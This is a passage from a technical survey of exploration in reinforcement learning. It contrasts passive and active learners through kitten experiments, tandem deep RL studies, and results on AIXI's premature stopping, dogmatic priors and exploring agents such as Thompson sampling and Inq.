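The comparison may seem unfair to the passive learner when its data come from a logging policy that knows nothing about the environment. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2021) gives the learner much more help. An adviser knows every environment that might be the real one, but not which one is real, and chooses the best possible set of actions to record. For each action, the learner sees the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what follows, as if someone had repeated the action infinitely often. The learner also knows that an action's value is a weighted sum of known features, so it only has to find the weights. The only restriction is that the adviser must choose all the actions before seeing any result.

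In one of Zanette's constructions, a safe action has a value of 0.5. Every other action is a point with no negative coordinates in a d-dimensional ball. The action at one special direction, w, has a value of 1 in half the environments and 0 in the other half. Rewards differ between the two halves only for actions very close to w. For other actions, the next state depends on w but not on whether the action at w has a value of 1 or 0.

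An active learner first tests one action along each of the d axes. The probabilities of moving to the next state give the coordinates of w. The learner then tries the action at w and sees whether it brings a reward. After these d + 1 tests, the learner knows the best policy.

The adviser can include the same d axis tests in a fixed dataset, so the passive learner can also work out w. But the adviser did not know w beforehand, so it could not include the action in that direction. The learner knows which observation it is missing but cannot obtain it, so it cannot tell whether to take that action, which is worth either 1 or 0, or the safe 0.5. To be sure of covering w, the dataset has to include actions close to every possible direction. With 20 dimensions and a discount factor of 0.99, Zanette's bound is more than 70 billion actions, compared with 21 for the active learner.

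This gap depends on the environment being too large to try every action in every state. In a small environment, the adviser could list them all, and exact feedback on each would be enough. With exact feedback, about dH planned tests are also enough for similar problems of fixed length H. Like the lock, the construction is a worst case. It proves that a well-planned dataset can fail where one follow-up question would succeed, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

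### Two kittens, one set of movements

Psychologists have tried to isolate the effect of control with yoked experiments, in which two learners get the same experience but only one of them determines it. In the best-known example, Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair could walk, and its movements pulled the other, which could only ride, through an equivalent visual scene. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, an apparatus with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens told the two sides apart, but the passive kittens showed no sign of doing so.

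Hein and colleagues (1970) tested whether the passive kittens had become afraid to move. They covered one eye at a time, so that each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while being carried. On the cliff, the same kitten succeeded with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, so a general reluctance to move cannot explain the result.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel experiment. Walk and colleagues (1988) suspected that passive kittens failed because they paid less attention to their surroundings. They let some kittens watch toy cars race round a track and others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to judge depth without walking, but kittens with similar exposure to light and less to attend to did not. The toy cars are the stronger evidence that control of movement is unnecessary, because the go-cart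 still gave the kittens some control.

Experiments on people also gave mixed results. Held's team found that people wearing prisms, which shift the scene sideways, adapted when they walked but not when somebody pushed them in a wheelchair. They also did not adapt when they steered the wheelchair themselves, so controlling what they saw was not enough. Several other laboratories found as much adaptation with passive movement as with active movement. By the late 1970s, most researchers in the field had concluded that self-produced movement helps adaptation but is not essential.

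The yoked kittens also differ in more than who chooses where to go. Both see much the same scene, but only the active one can relate what it sees to signals from its own muscles, and it has more reason to look. Either of these differences, rather than the choice, could explain its advantage.

### The same experiment with machines

With software, both learners can receive exactly the same data, including the actions. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modelled their tandem experiment on the kitten study. Two neural networks with the same design learned to play Atari games. Each network estimated the value of every possible action from the current screen. The active network usually played the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Both networks trained on the resulting record, in identical batches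 and the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights. Training lasted up to 200 million steps per game.

Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn well from the same data that was sufficient for the active network. The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active network usually took, but their values for other actions were much less similar. After 100 million steps, their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of the recorded states, on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the error grew with training.

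This resembles on-policy convergence, where an agent's forecasts become accurate along its own path but can stay wrong elsewhere. When the active network overestimates an action, it tries that action, gets a worse result than it predicted and corrects the estimate. The passive network can make the same mistake without seeing the result during training, because it takes the overrated action only in the test. By then it may be in a state that the record hardly covers.

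Ostrovski and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The networks learn partly from their own estimates of later values, which can magnify errors. Training the passive network on the active one's estimates instead stopped it from overestimating values but closed only a little of the performance gap. More training on the same data made the passive network worse. It did better relative to the active one when the recorded data included more random actions, as one would expect if rarely tried actions caused the gap.

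In their forked experiment, they trained one network, copied it, and froze the original. The frozen network kept playing, and the copy continued training on the data this produced. The copy therefore started out playing well and learned from data generated by its own initial policy. Its performance still collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games, so the cause cannot be a bad starting point or data from a different network's policy.

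When 10% to 20% of the passive network's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and an even mixture removed it. The tandem problem is therefore different from the lock, where a random logger almost never records the decisive event. The tandem data is good enough for the active network, but the passive network generalises wrongly from it to actions that it rarely sees. A learner that kept a separate estimate for every state and action could avoid this with enough data, but a neural network has to generalise.

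### Learning a model of the world from someone else's data

One possible remedy is to learn how the environment works rather than the values of actions, since the laws of a game or a robot's body do not depend on which agent is acting. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DreamerV3, a system that learns a predictive model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. The 31 tasks were mostly simulated robot movement and manipulation, with a million steps each. An active agent collected the data. A tandem agent received the same batches in the same order, and a passive agent could sample from the complete record from the start.

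The agents without control still did worse on many tasks. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The median place on its final route had appeared 650 times in the training record, compared with 54.5 times for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. A policy trained inside an imperfect model tends to exploit the model's mistakes. When the active agent does this, its next episode supplies data from the places where the model is wrong, which helps correct it. The other two agents get no such correction and drift into states that their models predict badly.

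Passive agents did even worse when Chen and colleagues trained them only on the second half of the active agent's record, after the active agent had become more skilled, because skilled play covers fewer situations. They did much better on many tasks when trained on data from an agent rewarded for reaching states that its model could not yet predict. On two difficult tasks, however, too much of this data was irrelevant, and a mixture of exploration and task reward worked better.

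Letting the passive agent collect an extra 10% of data with its own policy brought its performance up to the active agent's. Chen and colleagues then let it collect data only when its model's errors on its own test episodes rose to more than 1.35 times the errors on the recorded data. The results were similar, with an average of 5.67% extra data. The agent also had to run four test episodes every 5,000 steps to decide when it needed more data, so that figure somewhat understates its contact with the environment. Chen and colleagues recommend that people who record expert demonstrations to train robots also record exploration.

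## How AIXI decides whether to explore, and why it can stop too soon

AIXI collects its own data, so it could fill the gaps that trouble a passive learner. But its formula contains no bonus for curiosity and no rule that makes it occasionally try something new. AIXI tries an unfamiliar action only when the reward it expects to gain, including from what it learns, is greater than the reward it expects to give up.

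### What one press of B is worth

On the two-button panel, A gives a reward of 0.5, and B gives 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Pressing A leaves p unchanged, so an agent that prefers A now will make the same choice at the next step. It therefore presses B either immediately or never.

If it never presses B, its value is 0.5. If it presses B at once, it receives 1 with probability p, keeps pressing B and has a value of 1. With probability 1 − p it receives nothing at this step and goes back to A, and the discounted value of the later rewards is γ/2. Pressing B is the better plan when

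```
p · 1 + (1 − p) · γ/2 > 1/2,   that is, when   p > (1 − γ) / (2 − γ)
```

| Discount factor γ | Steps that carry 99% of the weight | Press B if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 0.091 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 0.0010 |

A far-sighted agent explores even when success is much less likely, because it loses one step's reward if the press fails but gains reward at every later step if the press leads to a discovery.

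The value of information is the increase in expected future reward from learning something before making later choices. We can find it here by comparing the plan above with one in which the agent presses B once and must then return to A whatever happens. The second plan is worth (1 − γ)p + γ/2. The first is worth γp/2 more, which is the value of the information. If p is below one half, pressing B also loses (1 − γ)(1/2 − p) in expected reward, because A would have given more on average at that step. The information is worth more than this loss exactly when p is above the threshold. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.3, the information is worth 0.149 and the loss is 0.002. With p = 0.005, the information is worth about 0.0025 and the loss is about 0.0050.

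AIXI's formula includes this comparison without a separate term for it, because AIXI's later choices can depend on the reward it got from B. An average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages, so information gained without giving up reward never lowers the value of AIXI's plan. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI implicitly solves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting (earning reward from what it already knows).

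At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.005, the agent never presses B. If B is good, the agent earns 0.5 per step forever when it could earn 1. A higher γ would lower the threshold, but for every γ below 1 there is some p too small to justify even one press.

### A button that may start paying later

An agent that begins by exploring can later stop. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action, like button A, always gives a reward of 0.5. The other, B, gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else never gives a reward. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to B never giving a reward and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its rewards starting at step i, which is 1/4 for step 0 and 1/12 for step 1.

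At step 0, the agent can press B and, if it gets nothing, return to A for good. This plan is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 it would get by never trying B. If the agent presses B at step 100 and gets nothing, the result rules out every starting time up to 100, and the probability that B will ever pay falls to 1/103. Even if we assume that B, if it ever pays, will do so at the next press, that press is worth only 1/103 + 102/103 × 0.45, or about 0.455. This is less than 0.5, so the agent never presses B again.

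By the same arithmetic, a failure at any step from 9 onward ends the search, because the probability that B will ever give a reward is then at most 1/12, below the threshold of 1/11 for γ = 0.9. An agent that keeps getting nothing from B therefore never presses it more than ten times. If B starts giving rewards after the last press, the agent will not find out.

### Two standards for the long run

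To say whether such an agent has failed, theorists need a standard that some learner could meet. One candidate is regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the policy that would have been best from the start. But Leike describes two environments in which no agent can keep regret low in both. In one, the first action α leads to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever, and β leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever. In the other, the actions are swapped. Whichever action the agent takes first, it loses a full unit of reward at every step in one of the two environments.

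Lattimore and Hutter therefore compare the agent with the best policy from wherever it now stands. Let V*(μ | h) be the highest value that any policy can reach in the true environment μ after the history h. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every environment μ of the class,

```
V*(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0   with probability 1
```

as π itself produces an ever longer history h. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average of this gap has to vanish:

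```
(1/n) · Σ_(t = 1 to n) [ V*(μ | hₜ) − V(π, μ | hₜ) ] → 0   with probability 1
```

where hₜ is the history before step t.

Suppose B is good and an agent always presses it, except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it presses A. With γ = 0.99, each press of A creates a gap of at least 0.005. These gaps keep recurring, so the agent is not strongly optimal. But it presses A only 20 times in the first million steps, and the average gap shrinks toward zero, so it is weakly optimal. Leike also uses a third standard, asymptotic optimality in mean, which requires the expected gap to go to zero. An agent that meets this standard may keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as their probability at each step approaches zero.

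Under all of these standards, an agent's past actions don't count against it. An agent that has entered hell counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

### The good enough effect

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that neither AIXI nor any other agent that maximises expected reward under a fixed Bayesian mixture of this kind has that property.

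Leike's version of the proof starts with an environment μ that discourages exploration. The action "stay" gives a reward of 0.5. The action "explore" begins a run of steps that give no reward. A run that starts at step t lasts until only 1/t of the discounted weight is left. With γ = 0.99, the run lasts 459 steps if it starts at t = 100 and 917 steps if it starts at t = 10,000. Exploring at step t is therefore worth at most 1/t.

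Suppose that AIXI explored infinitely often in this environment. The true value of its policy at the steps when it set out would approach zero, and by on-policy convergence, so would AIXI's estimate of that value. But the true environment μ is deterministic and consistent with every percept so far, so its weight never drops below its initial value w(μ). Staying is worth 0.5 in μ, so AIXI always estimates that its best plan is worth at least w(μ)/2. This is a contradiction, so AIXI explores only finitely often, and after some step T it always stays.

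A second environment is identical up to step T, but "explore" gives a reward of 1 at every step after that. AIXI receives the same percepts in both environments, so it takes the same actions and keeps receiving 0.5. It falls short of the best policy by 0.5 at every later step, and averaging over time does not shrink the gap. Orseau called this the good enough effect, because the agent settles on a strategy that is good enough that further exploration does not seem worthwhile.

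AIXI's mixture gives the second environment a weight above zero from the start. That would be enough for a passive predictor. Solomonoff induction may predict badly just after a source changes, but it observes the change, and its total error stays within the bound. AIXI, however, observes the change only if it takes the action that reveals it. An environment in which the agent fails this way exists for every prior, though which environment it is depends on the prior, because T does.

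### How far ahead an agent can look and still learn

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether some other kind of agent could succeed where Bayesian agents fail. For deterministic policies in deterministic computable environments, they found that the answer depends on how future rewards are discounted.

Strong asymptotic optimality is impossible for every computable discount function. The proof uses two environments in which the agent chooses "up" or "down". In one, down is always worse, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing it in long runs. In the other, a long enough run of down earns a reward of 1, but only after the agent has stopped making such runs.

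No policy that a computer can run is weakly asymptotically optimal. An environment can contain a copy of the policy's program, compute the policy's next action, and give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. Lattimore and Hutter do not find this very troubling, since the environment must be about as complex as the policy and the world is not usually adversarial. But they see a possible arms race when the environment is a learning agent.

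That argument does not apply to incomputable policies, and for geometric discounting Lattimore and Hutter prove that a weakly optimal one exists. It explores in bursts that slowly grow longer and rarer. With a fixed γ, the number of steps that matter to the agent is also fixed, so the bursts eventually become long enough to test any plan that could make a difference, while their share of the time goes to zero. This can take very long, because the bursts last about log k steps at step k and reach 459 steps only after more than 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour.

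If the agent becomes more far-sighted as it ages, even weak optimality can be impossible. Suppose the reward at step k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). The weights from step t onward then sum to 1/t, and half of that lies beyond step 2t. At step 1,000, for example, half of the remaining weight comes after step 2,000. Finding out whether a long run of "down" unlocks a reward can therefore take as long as the agent has already lived. If the agent makes such runs infinitely often, it has spent half its life on each one by the time the run ends, and its average value keeps falling short of the best by at least a fixed amount. If it makes only finitely many, the reward can lie behind the next run, which it never makes. In the proof, its value then falls short of the best by at least 1/8 at every later step.

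Leike stresses that the impossibility results for strong and weak optimality cover only deterministic policies. A policy that chooses at random can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring shrinks toward zero, so the expected reward lost to exploration also shrinks. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs a strongly optimal agent with a bounded horizon that explores at random. Orseau's result still applies to AIXI, because it covers every policy that is optimal under the mixture.

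Bayesian agents like AIXI do succeed in some narrower classes of environments. For example, they are strongly asymptotically optimal in Markov decision processes with finitely many states where the agent can always get from any state to any other, provided its horizon grows without limit. Exploring such an environment to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, and as the horizon grows, the share of value lost during those steps shrinks toward zero. If the horizon stays bounded, as it does with geometric discounting, the guarantee fails even in this class, because the agent's prior can keep it from exploring.

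### A prior that forbids departures

In Orseau's proof, the agent stops exploring because of its experience. A prior can have the same effect before the agent has any experience. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow a policy someone else has chosen.

Choose any computable deterministic policy π and a small number ε. For every environment ν in AIXI's mixture, add a twin. The twin behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 for ever. Let ρ be the mixture of all the twins, with the same weights that ξ gives the originals. The new mixture is

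```
ξ′ = ε · ξ + (1 − ε) · ρ
```

Every computable environment still has a weight above zero, so ξ′ is as universal as ξ.

While the agent obeys π, each environment and its twin give the same probabilities to everything it sees. The two halves of ξ′ therefore keep their weights of ε and 1 − ε however long the history becomes. This is the problem of two causal models that fit the same records, now inside the agent's own prior. At any history h that is consistent with π, the agent compares

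```
value of obeying π from now on:  V(π, ξ | h)
value of any departure:          at most ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · 0 = ε
```

So it obeys whenever V(π, ξ | h) is greater than ε.

If π is "always press A" and ε is 0.01, ξ′ assigns probability 0.99 to a press of B leading to hell. With p = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, that press is worth 0.6465 under the original mixture but less than 0.0065 under ξ′. Staying with A is worth 0.5, so the agent presses A for ever. On-policy convergence doesn't correct this, because π really does earn the 0.5 that the agent expects. The agent would abandon π only if it expected π to earn almost nothing, since it would then have little to lose.

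Leike and Hutter apply the construction to tasks that look easy. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep pressing any button with a nonzero expected reward. In a Markov decision process, it can keep AIXI in any loop that gives some reward. If the task is to predict bits for a reward of 1 per correct guess, the prior can make AIXI follow a policy π that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. With a horizon of a single step, however, AIXI succeeds at this prediction task whatever its prior, because it ignores any punishment that would come later.

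A universal prior comes from a choice of universal computer, so the dogmatic prior amounts to an unfortunate choice of computer. It would do little damage to prediction. With ε = 0.01, every ordinary hypothesis keeps one hundredth of its weight, as if its shortest program had grown by fewer than seven bits. The bound on Solomonoff induction's total error over all time would rise by ln 100, or about 4.6. The same change in AIXI's prior can determine every action it takes. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no counterpart to the invariance theorem, which says that a change of universal computer raises the bound on a predictor's total error by at most a constant.

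A second construction, the indifference prior, works for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. The universal computer reads the first m bits of each program as a list of instructions to flip or keep each of the agent's binary actions. All 2ᵐ lists have equal weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same mixture of outcomes. Every policy then has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter admit that this computer is unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer and has to match the agent's lifetime.

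### What remains of AIXI's optimality

These constructions bear on the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy as its average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

```
Υ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V(π, ν)
```

Here V(π, ν) is the policy's value at the start. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. If the priors differ, its score can be almost anything. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original measure, because the prior can make it follow a policy that does nearly as badly as possible. They also show that any computable policy, even "do nothing", gets almost the highest possible score under some universal prior.

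AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. Suppose a rival beats a policy π in some environment. Then the two must choose different actions after some history. One computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not do at least as well everywhere. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's good properties, but it gives no reason to prefer AIXI, since every policy has it.

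Leike and Hutter conclude that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". Of the optimality standards that Leike reviews, only asymptotic optimality both excludes some policies and does not depend on the prior, and AIXI does not meet it. It is still true, as Genewein and colleagues state, that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's prior, but the dogmatic agent that presses A for ever is also optimal under its own prior.

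### Is it a mistake to stop?

Stopping is correct given the agent's beliefs. If five out of 1,000 panels have a good B, then p = 0.005 is an accurate probability. With γ = 0.99, agents that never press B have a value of 0.5 on every panel. Agents that try B once have a value of 1 on the five good panels and 0.495 on the other 995, for an average of 0.4975. Their average is lower because the total gain on the five good panels is smaller than the total loss on the rest.

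The loss can be far greater with more buttons. In an example of Leike's, one known button gives a reward slightly below 1, one hidden button among n others gives exactly 1, and the rest give 0. Suppose n is 1,000, the known button gives 0.999, and the agent has 1,000 steps. Pressing the known button every time loses 1 unit of reward in total compared with knowing the best button from the start, while searching until the agent finds the best button loses about 500 on average.

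Exploration can also be dangerous. If a bad B would end all future reward, the agent should press B only if p is above one half, instead of above 0.0099, even though γ and both buttons' immediate rewards are unchanged. No fixed rate of exploration suits both panels, so the right amount depends on what the agent believes about the risks. Cohen and colleagues (2020) call it "reasonable behavior" for AIXI to decide that exploring further isn't worth the risk. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and few people would call that a mistake, even though he might have been missing a great deal.

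Genewein and colleagues count automatic stopping as a merit. Some reinforcement-learning systems add a bonus for novel or unpredictable observations, which can reward an agent for watching random noise that teaches it nothing useful. AIXI explores only when it expects the result to be useful and, in their words, "naturally stops exploring" once it is sufficiently certain about the environment. This is better than a crude bonus, but an agent can be certain without having learned anything. The dogmatic agent is 99% sure of hell before its first action, and nothing it later experiences changes that figure. Automatic stopping is therefore a merit only if the agent's prior was reasonable.

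A sensible prior may be all that AIXI needs. Leike and Hutter suggest that their examples of bad priors, such as the dogmatic prior, could guide a search for a natural universal computer, but they also describe why the search is hard. Markus Müller tried to rank universal computers by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the ranking he wanted does not exist. Another proposal is to allow only computers that can simulate some reference computer, and be simulated by it, with short programs. Someone must still choose the reference computer, and the rule may not exclude simple dogmas, because for a simple policy such as "always press A" and a simple value of ε, the translating programs can be short in both directions. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from relevant sources and train an approximate universal predictor on it,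 so that the starting beliefs come from evidence.

Orseau's result holds for every prior, but it matters less if the prior is good, because AIXI then stops too soon only in environments it was right to consider improbable. That is acceptable to someone who wants high expected reward, but not to someone who wants a guarantee for every computable environment. The disagreement over AIXI's stopping is largely about which of these an agent should have.

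Another reply leaves the prior alone and changes the agent's early experience. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* proposes a phase of pure learning, in which an operator forces the agent to take varied actions. On the panel with the dogmatic prior, this works almost at once. The operator forces one press of B. If B gives a reward of 1, that refutes every twin that predicted hell. If B gives 0, the next press of A refutes them by giving 0.5. The agent then has the original mixture ξ and can plan sensibly.

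Leike's account of an older theorem of Hutter's gives this idea some support. If another policy has produced a history that explores the class of environments thoroughly enough, a Bayesian agent learns from that history how to act optimally. AIXI can therefore make good use of better data, and its weakness lies in the data it chooses to collect. It is hard to know when to end the exploration phase. Leike points out that an agent cannot explore until its policy is good enough and then switch, because checking this would require knowing the true environment. A phase of fixed length can also fail, because the environment may change after the phase ends, like the one in Orseau's proof. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead recommends adding an exploration component to AIXI, so that the agent keeps exploring when maximizing expected reward alone would lead it to stop.

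## Agents designed to explore

Theorists who wanted an agent that keeps learning have mostly kept AIXI's mixture of environments and changed how the agent chooses actions. The most radical change removes reward from the agent's objective.

### Learning as the only goal

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau described an agent that needs no teacher to define rewards for it. It plans as AIXI does, but what it tries to collect is surprise: a percept counts for more the less probable the mixture considered it. This is the entropy-seeking agent. Two years later, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, introduced the information-seeking agent, which collects changes in its own beliefs. Let hₖ be the history before step k, and w(ν | hₖ) the weight of environment ν after that history. Planning at step t for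 the steps up to m, the two agents maximize

```
entropy-seeking:       E[ Σ_(k = t to m) −ln ξ(eₖ | hₖ, aₖ) ]
information-seeking:   E[ Σ_(k = t to m) KL( w(· | hₖ₊₁) ‖ w(· | hₖ) ) ]
```

where E averages over the futures that the policy and the mixture ξ produce together. The KL divergence in the second line compares the weights after a percept with the weights before it. A percept that leaves all the weights unchanged scores zero, however improbable it was.

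An identity connects the two scores. Write Ent for the entropy of a distribution, which is its average surprise, −Σ p ln p. For any single action,

```
Ent(ξ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ) + Σ_ν w(ν) · Ent(ν)
```

The left side is the entropy-seeker's expected surprise. The first sum on the right is the expected information gain, and the second is noise, the surprise that would remain even if the agent knew which environment was real. Deterministic environments have no noise, so the two agents have the same objective in them.

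Suppose the two-button panel has a third button, C, which the agent knows will display one of 256 patterns at random at each press. If p, the probability that B is good, is 0.3, the first press of B has an expected surprise of 0.61, and later presses have none because the agent knows what B gives. Every press of C has a surprise of ln 256, or about 5.55, so the entropy-seeker presses C forever and never finds out what B does. For the information-seeker, C is worth nothing and B is worth 0.61, so it presses B once. After that it has nothing left to learn and is indifferent between all three buttons.

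An information-seeker that did not know C was random would watch the patterns for a while. But its total expected information gain over its lifetime cannot exceed the entropy of its initial weights, so it must eventually lose interest. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, that limit is 6.9 nats, which is less than the entropy-seeker gets from two presses of C.

Orseau and colleagues prove that the information-seeker learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which on-policy convergence does not guarantee. If the surviving hypotheses still disagree about an action's outcome, the agent can expect to gain information by taking it, and so has a reason to do so. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), Leike and Hutter report that both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments. They are optimal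 with respect to their own objectives, which do not include reward, so an information-seeker that has just discovered that B is good has no reason to press it again.

Information gain also measures all facts the same way, whether or not they could affect a decision. Learning the panel's serial number counts as much as learning how much reward B gives, if both resolve the same amount of uncertainty. In *Exploration Potential*, Leike (2016) proposes a measure of exploration that takes rewards into account, and uses it to derive a necessary and sufficient criterion for asymptotic optimality.

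### Bursts of exploration

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in a 2013 thesis, alternates between AIXI and the information-seeker. As Aslanides and colleagues describe it, the agent has a threshold εₜ that shrinks toward zero over time. At each decision, the agent calculates the most information it could expect to gain. If that exceeds εₜ, it follows the information-seeking policy for one effective horizon, which is enough steps to cover all but a fraction εₜ of the discounted weight. Otherwise it takes AIXI's action and checks again at the next step.

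This rule can break a dogmatic prior. The agent from the last section assigns probability 0.99 to a press of B leading to hell, with p at 0.3. Pressing B and then A would show whether the agent is in hell and, if not, whether B is good, for an expected information gain of 0.062. With a threshold of 1/t, the agent presses A for 16 steps and starts a burst at step 17. The prior delays exploration but cannot prevent it, because the agent no longer weighs the press against the reward it expects to lose. If B does lead to hell, the same burst takes the agent there.

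BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, even in stochastic environments, if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. The agent has only a finite amount of information to gain, so its bursts of exploration become rare, and between them it knows enough about every plan to choose well. During a burst it ignores reward, so its value can drop sharply each time. It also has to finish the burst, even if it gained all the information it was exploring for in the first two steps.

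The guarantee sets no limit on how long the agent takes to become good. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) proves that carefully combining the Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one achieves minimax sample-complexity bounds in a very general class of environments. Roughly, this means that no other agent can guarantee that it will need substantially less experience in the worst case.

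### Acting on one hypothesis at a time

Thompson sampling goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson. The agent draws one environment ρ at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights, and acts as if ρ were the true environment. After one effective horizon it draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. Unlike BayesExp, the agent needs no condition on how fast the horizon grows.

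The proof brings untried policies within the reach of on-policy convergence. Suppose that a hypothesis ρ keeps a weight above some fixed level. The agent then keeps drawing it, so ρ's best policy, π_ρ, is part of the agent's own behavior. If ρ made bad forecasts along π_ρ, the resulting percepts would lower its weight. The true environment μ also keeps its weight, so the agent keeps trying μ's best policy, π_μ, and ρ must forecast that policy's results correctly too. This gives

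```
V(π_μ, μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ρ) ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) ≈ V(π_ρ, μ)
```

The inequality holds because no policy has a higher value in ρ than π_ρ. The left end is the highest value possible in the real environment, and the right end is the value the agent gets there by acting on ρ. The two are therefore nearly equal with a probability that approaches 1.

Leike and colleagues also show that the agent is not strongly optimal. In their example, the action β earns a steady 0.5. Choosing α once earns nothing and brings the agent to a door, and choosing α again tries the door. Under hypothesis νₖ, the door opens after step k and leads to a better reward, but in the real environment it never opens. Some hypotheses with a later k always remain untested, so the agent keeps drawing them. At the door, it would do best to turn back, but it is committed to its hypothesis and tries the door. With γ = 0.99, it loses at least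 0.005 in value each time, and this happens infinitely often. The paper leaves open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, but Cohen and colleagues later list it among the weakly optimal agents.

If the environment is also recoverable, the agent's regret grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step vanishes. Recoverability means that an agent that behaves badly at first and then switches to the best policy loses less and less value compared with one that followed the best policy from the start. An environment with a lasting trap is not recoverable. Recoverability is a very demanding assumption under geometric discounting, because the horizon stays fixed and the environment has to allow ever faster recovery.

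Thompson sampling can be wasteful when success is improbable. In the earlier example of a perfect button hidden among 1,000 others, it gives up a lot of reward to search for the button, while AIXI keeps pressing the known one. But Thompson sampling can also behave almost exactly like AIXI. If the class of hypotheses includes the mixture ξ itself, we can give ξ a prior weight of 0.999. Experience never changes this weight, so the agent acts as AIXI would on 99.9% of its draws. The remaining 0.1% still makes it optimal in mean.

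Thompson sampling explores less widely than BayesExp. Suppose one button gives a reward of either 0 or 0.25, and another always gives 0.5. Pressing the first button isn't optimal under either hypothesis, so Thompson sampling never presses it. BayesExp, which seeks information, would press it to find out which reward it gives. If the agent's goal is reward, it does better here by ignoring the first button, as Thompson sampling does.

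### Expeditions that the agent can abandon

BayesExp and Thompson sampling both commit to a course of behavior for several steps, which lowers their reward when that behavior turns out badly. The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq) avoids this by deciding at every step whether to explore. Cohen and colleagues designed it to explore more often when it expects to learn more.

An expedition of length m is a plan for m steps, which may depend on what the agent sees along the way. For every m, Inq finds the expedition with the highest expected information gain. It also keeps track of the best expeditions that it could have begun k steps ago. At each step, it takes the next action of the m-step expedition that began k steps ago with probability

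```
min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)),  η · (expected information gain of that expedition) }
```

where η (eta) is a constant. With the remaining probability, it takes AIXI's action. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It allows all one-step expeditions together a share of at most 1/2, two-step expeditions 1/6, three-step expeditions 1/12, and so on.

Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including stochastic ones. Before this result, theorists did not know whether any agent could be. Inq's prior has finite entropy, which limits the total information it can gain. If an expedition stayed informative forever, Inq would complete it infinitely often and exceed that limit. The information available from expeditions of every length must therefore shrink to zero, and the probability of exploring shrinks with it. Once even the most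 informative expedition of a given length would reveal almost no new information, Inq's forecasts are nearly right for every course of action of that length. It can then choose the best one, and it explores too rarely to reduce its value noticeably.

The proof requires a bounded horizon, as with geometric discounting, so that forecasts of some fixed length cover nearly all of the agent's discounted future reward. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class. Inq is incomputable, as is any agent that is strongly optimal in this class.

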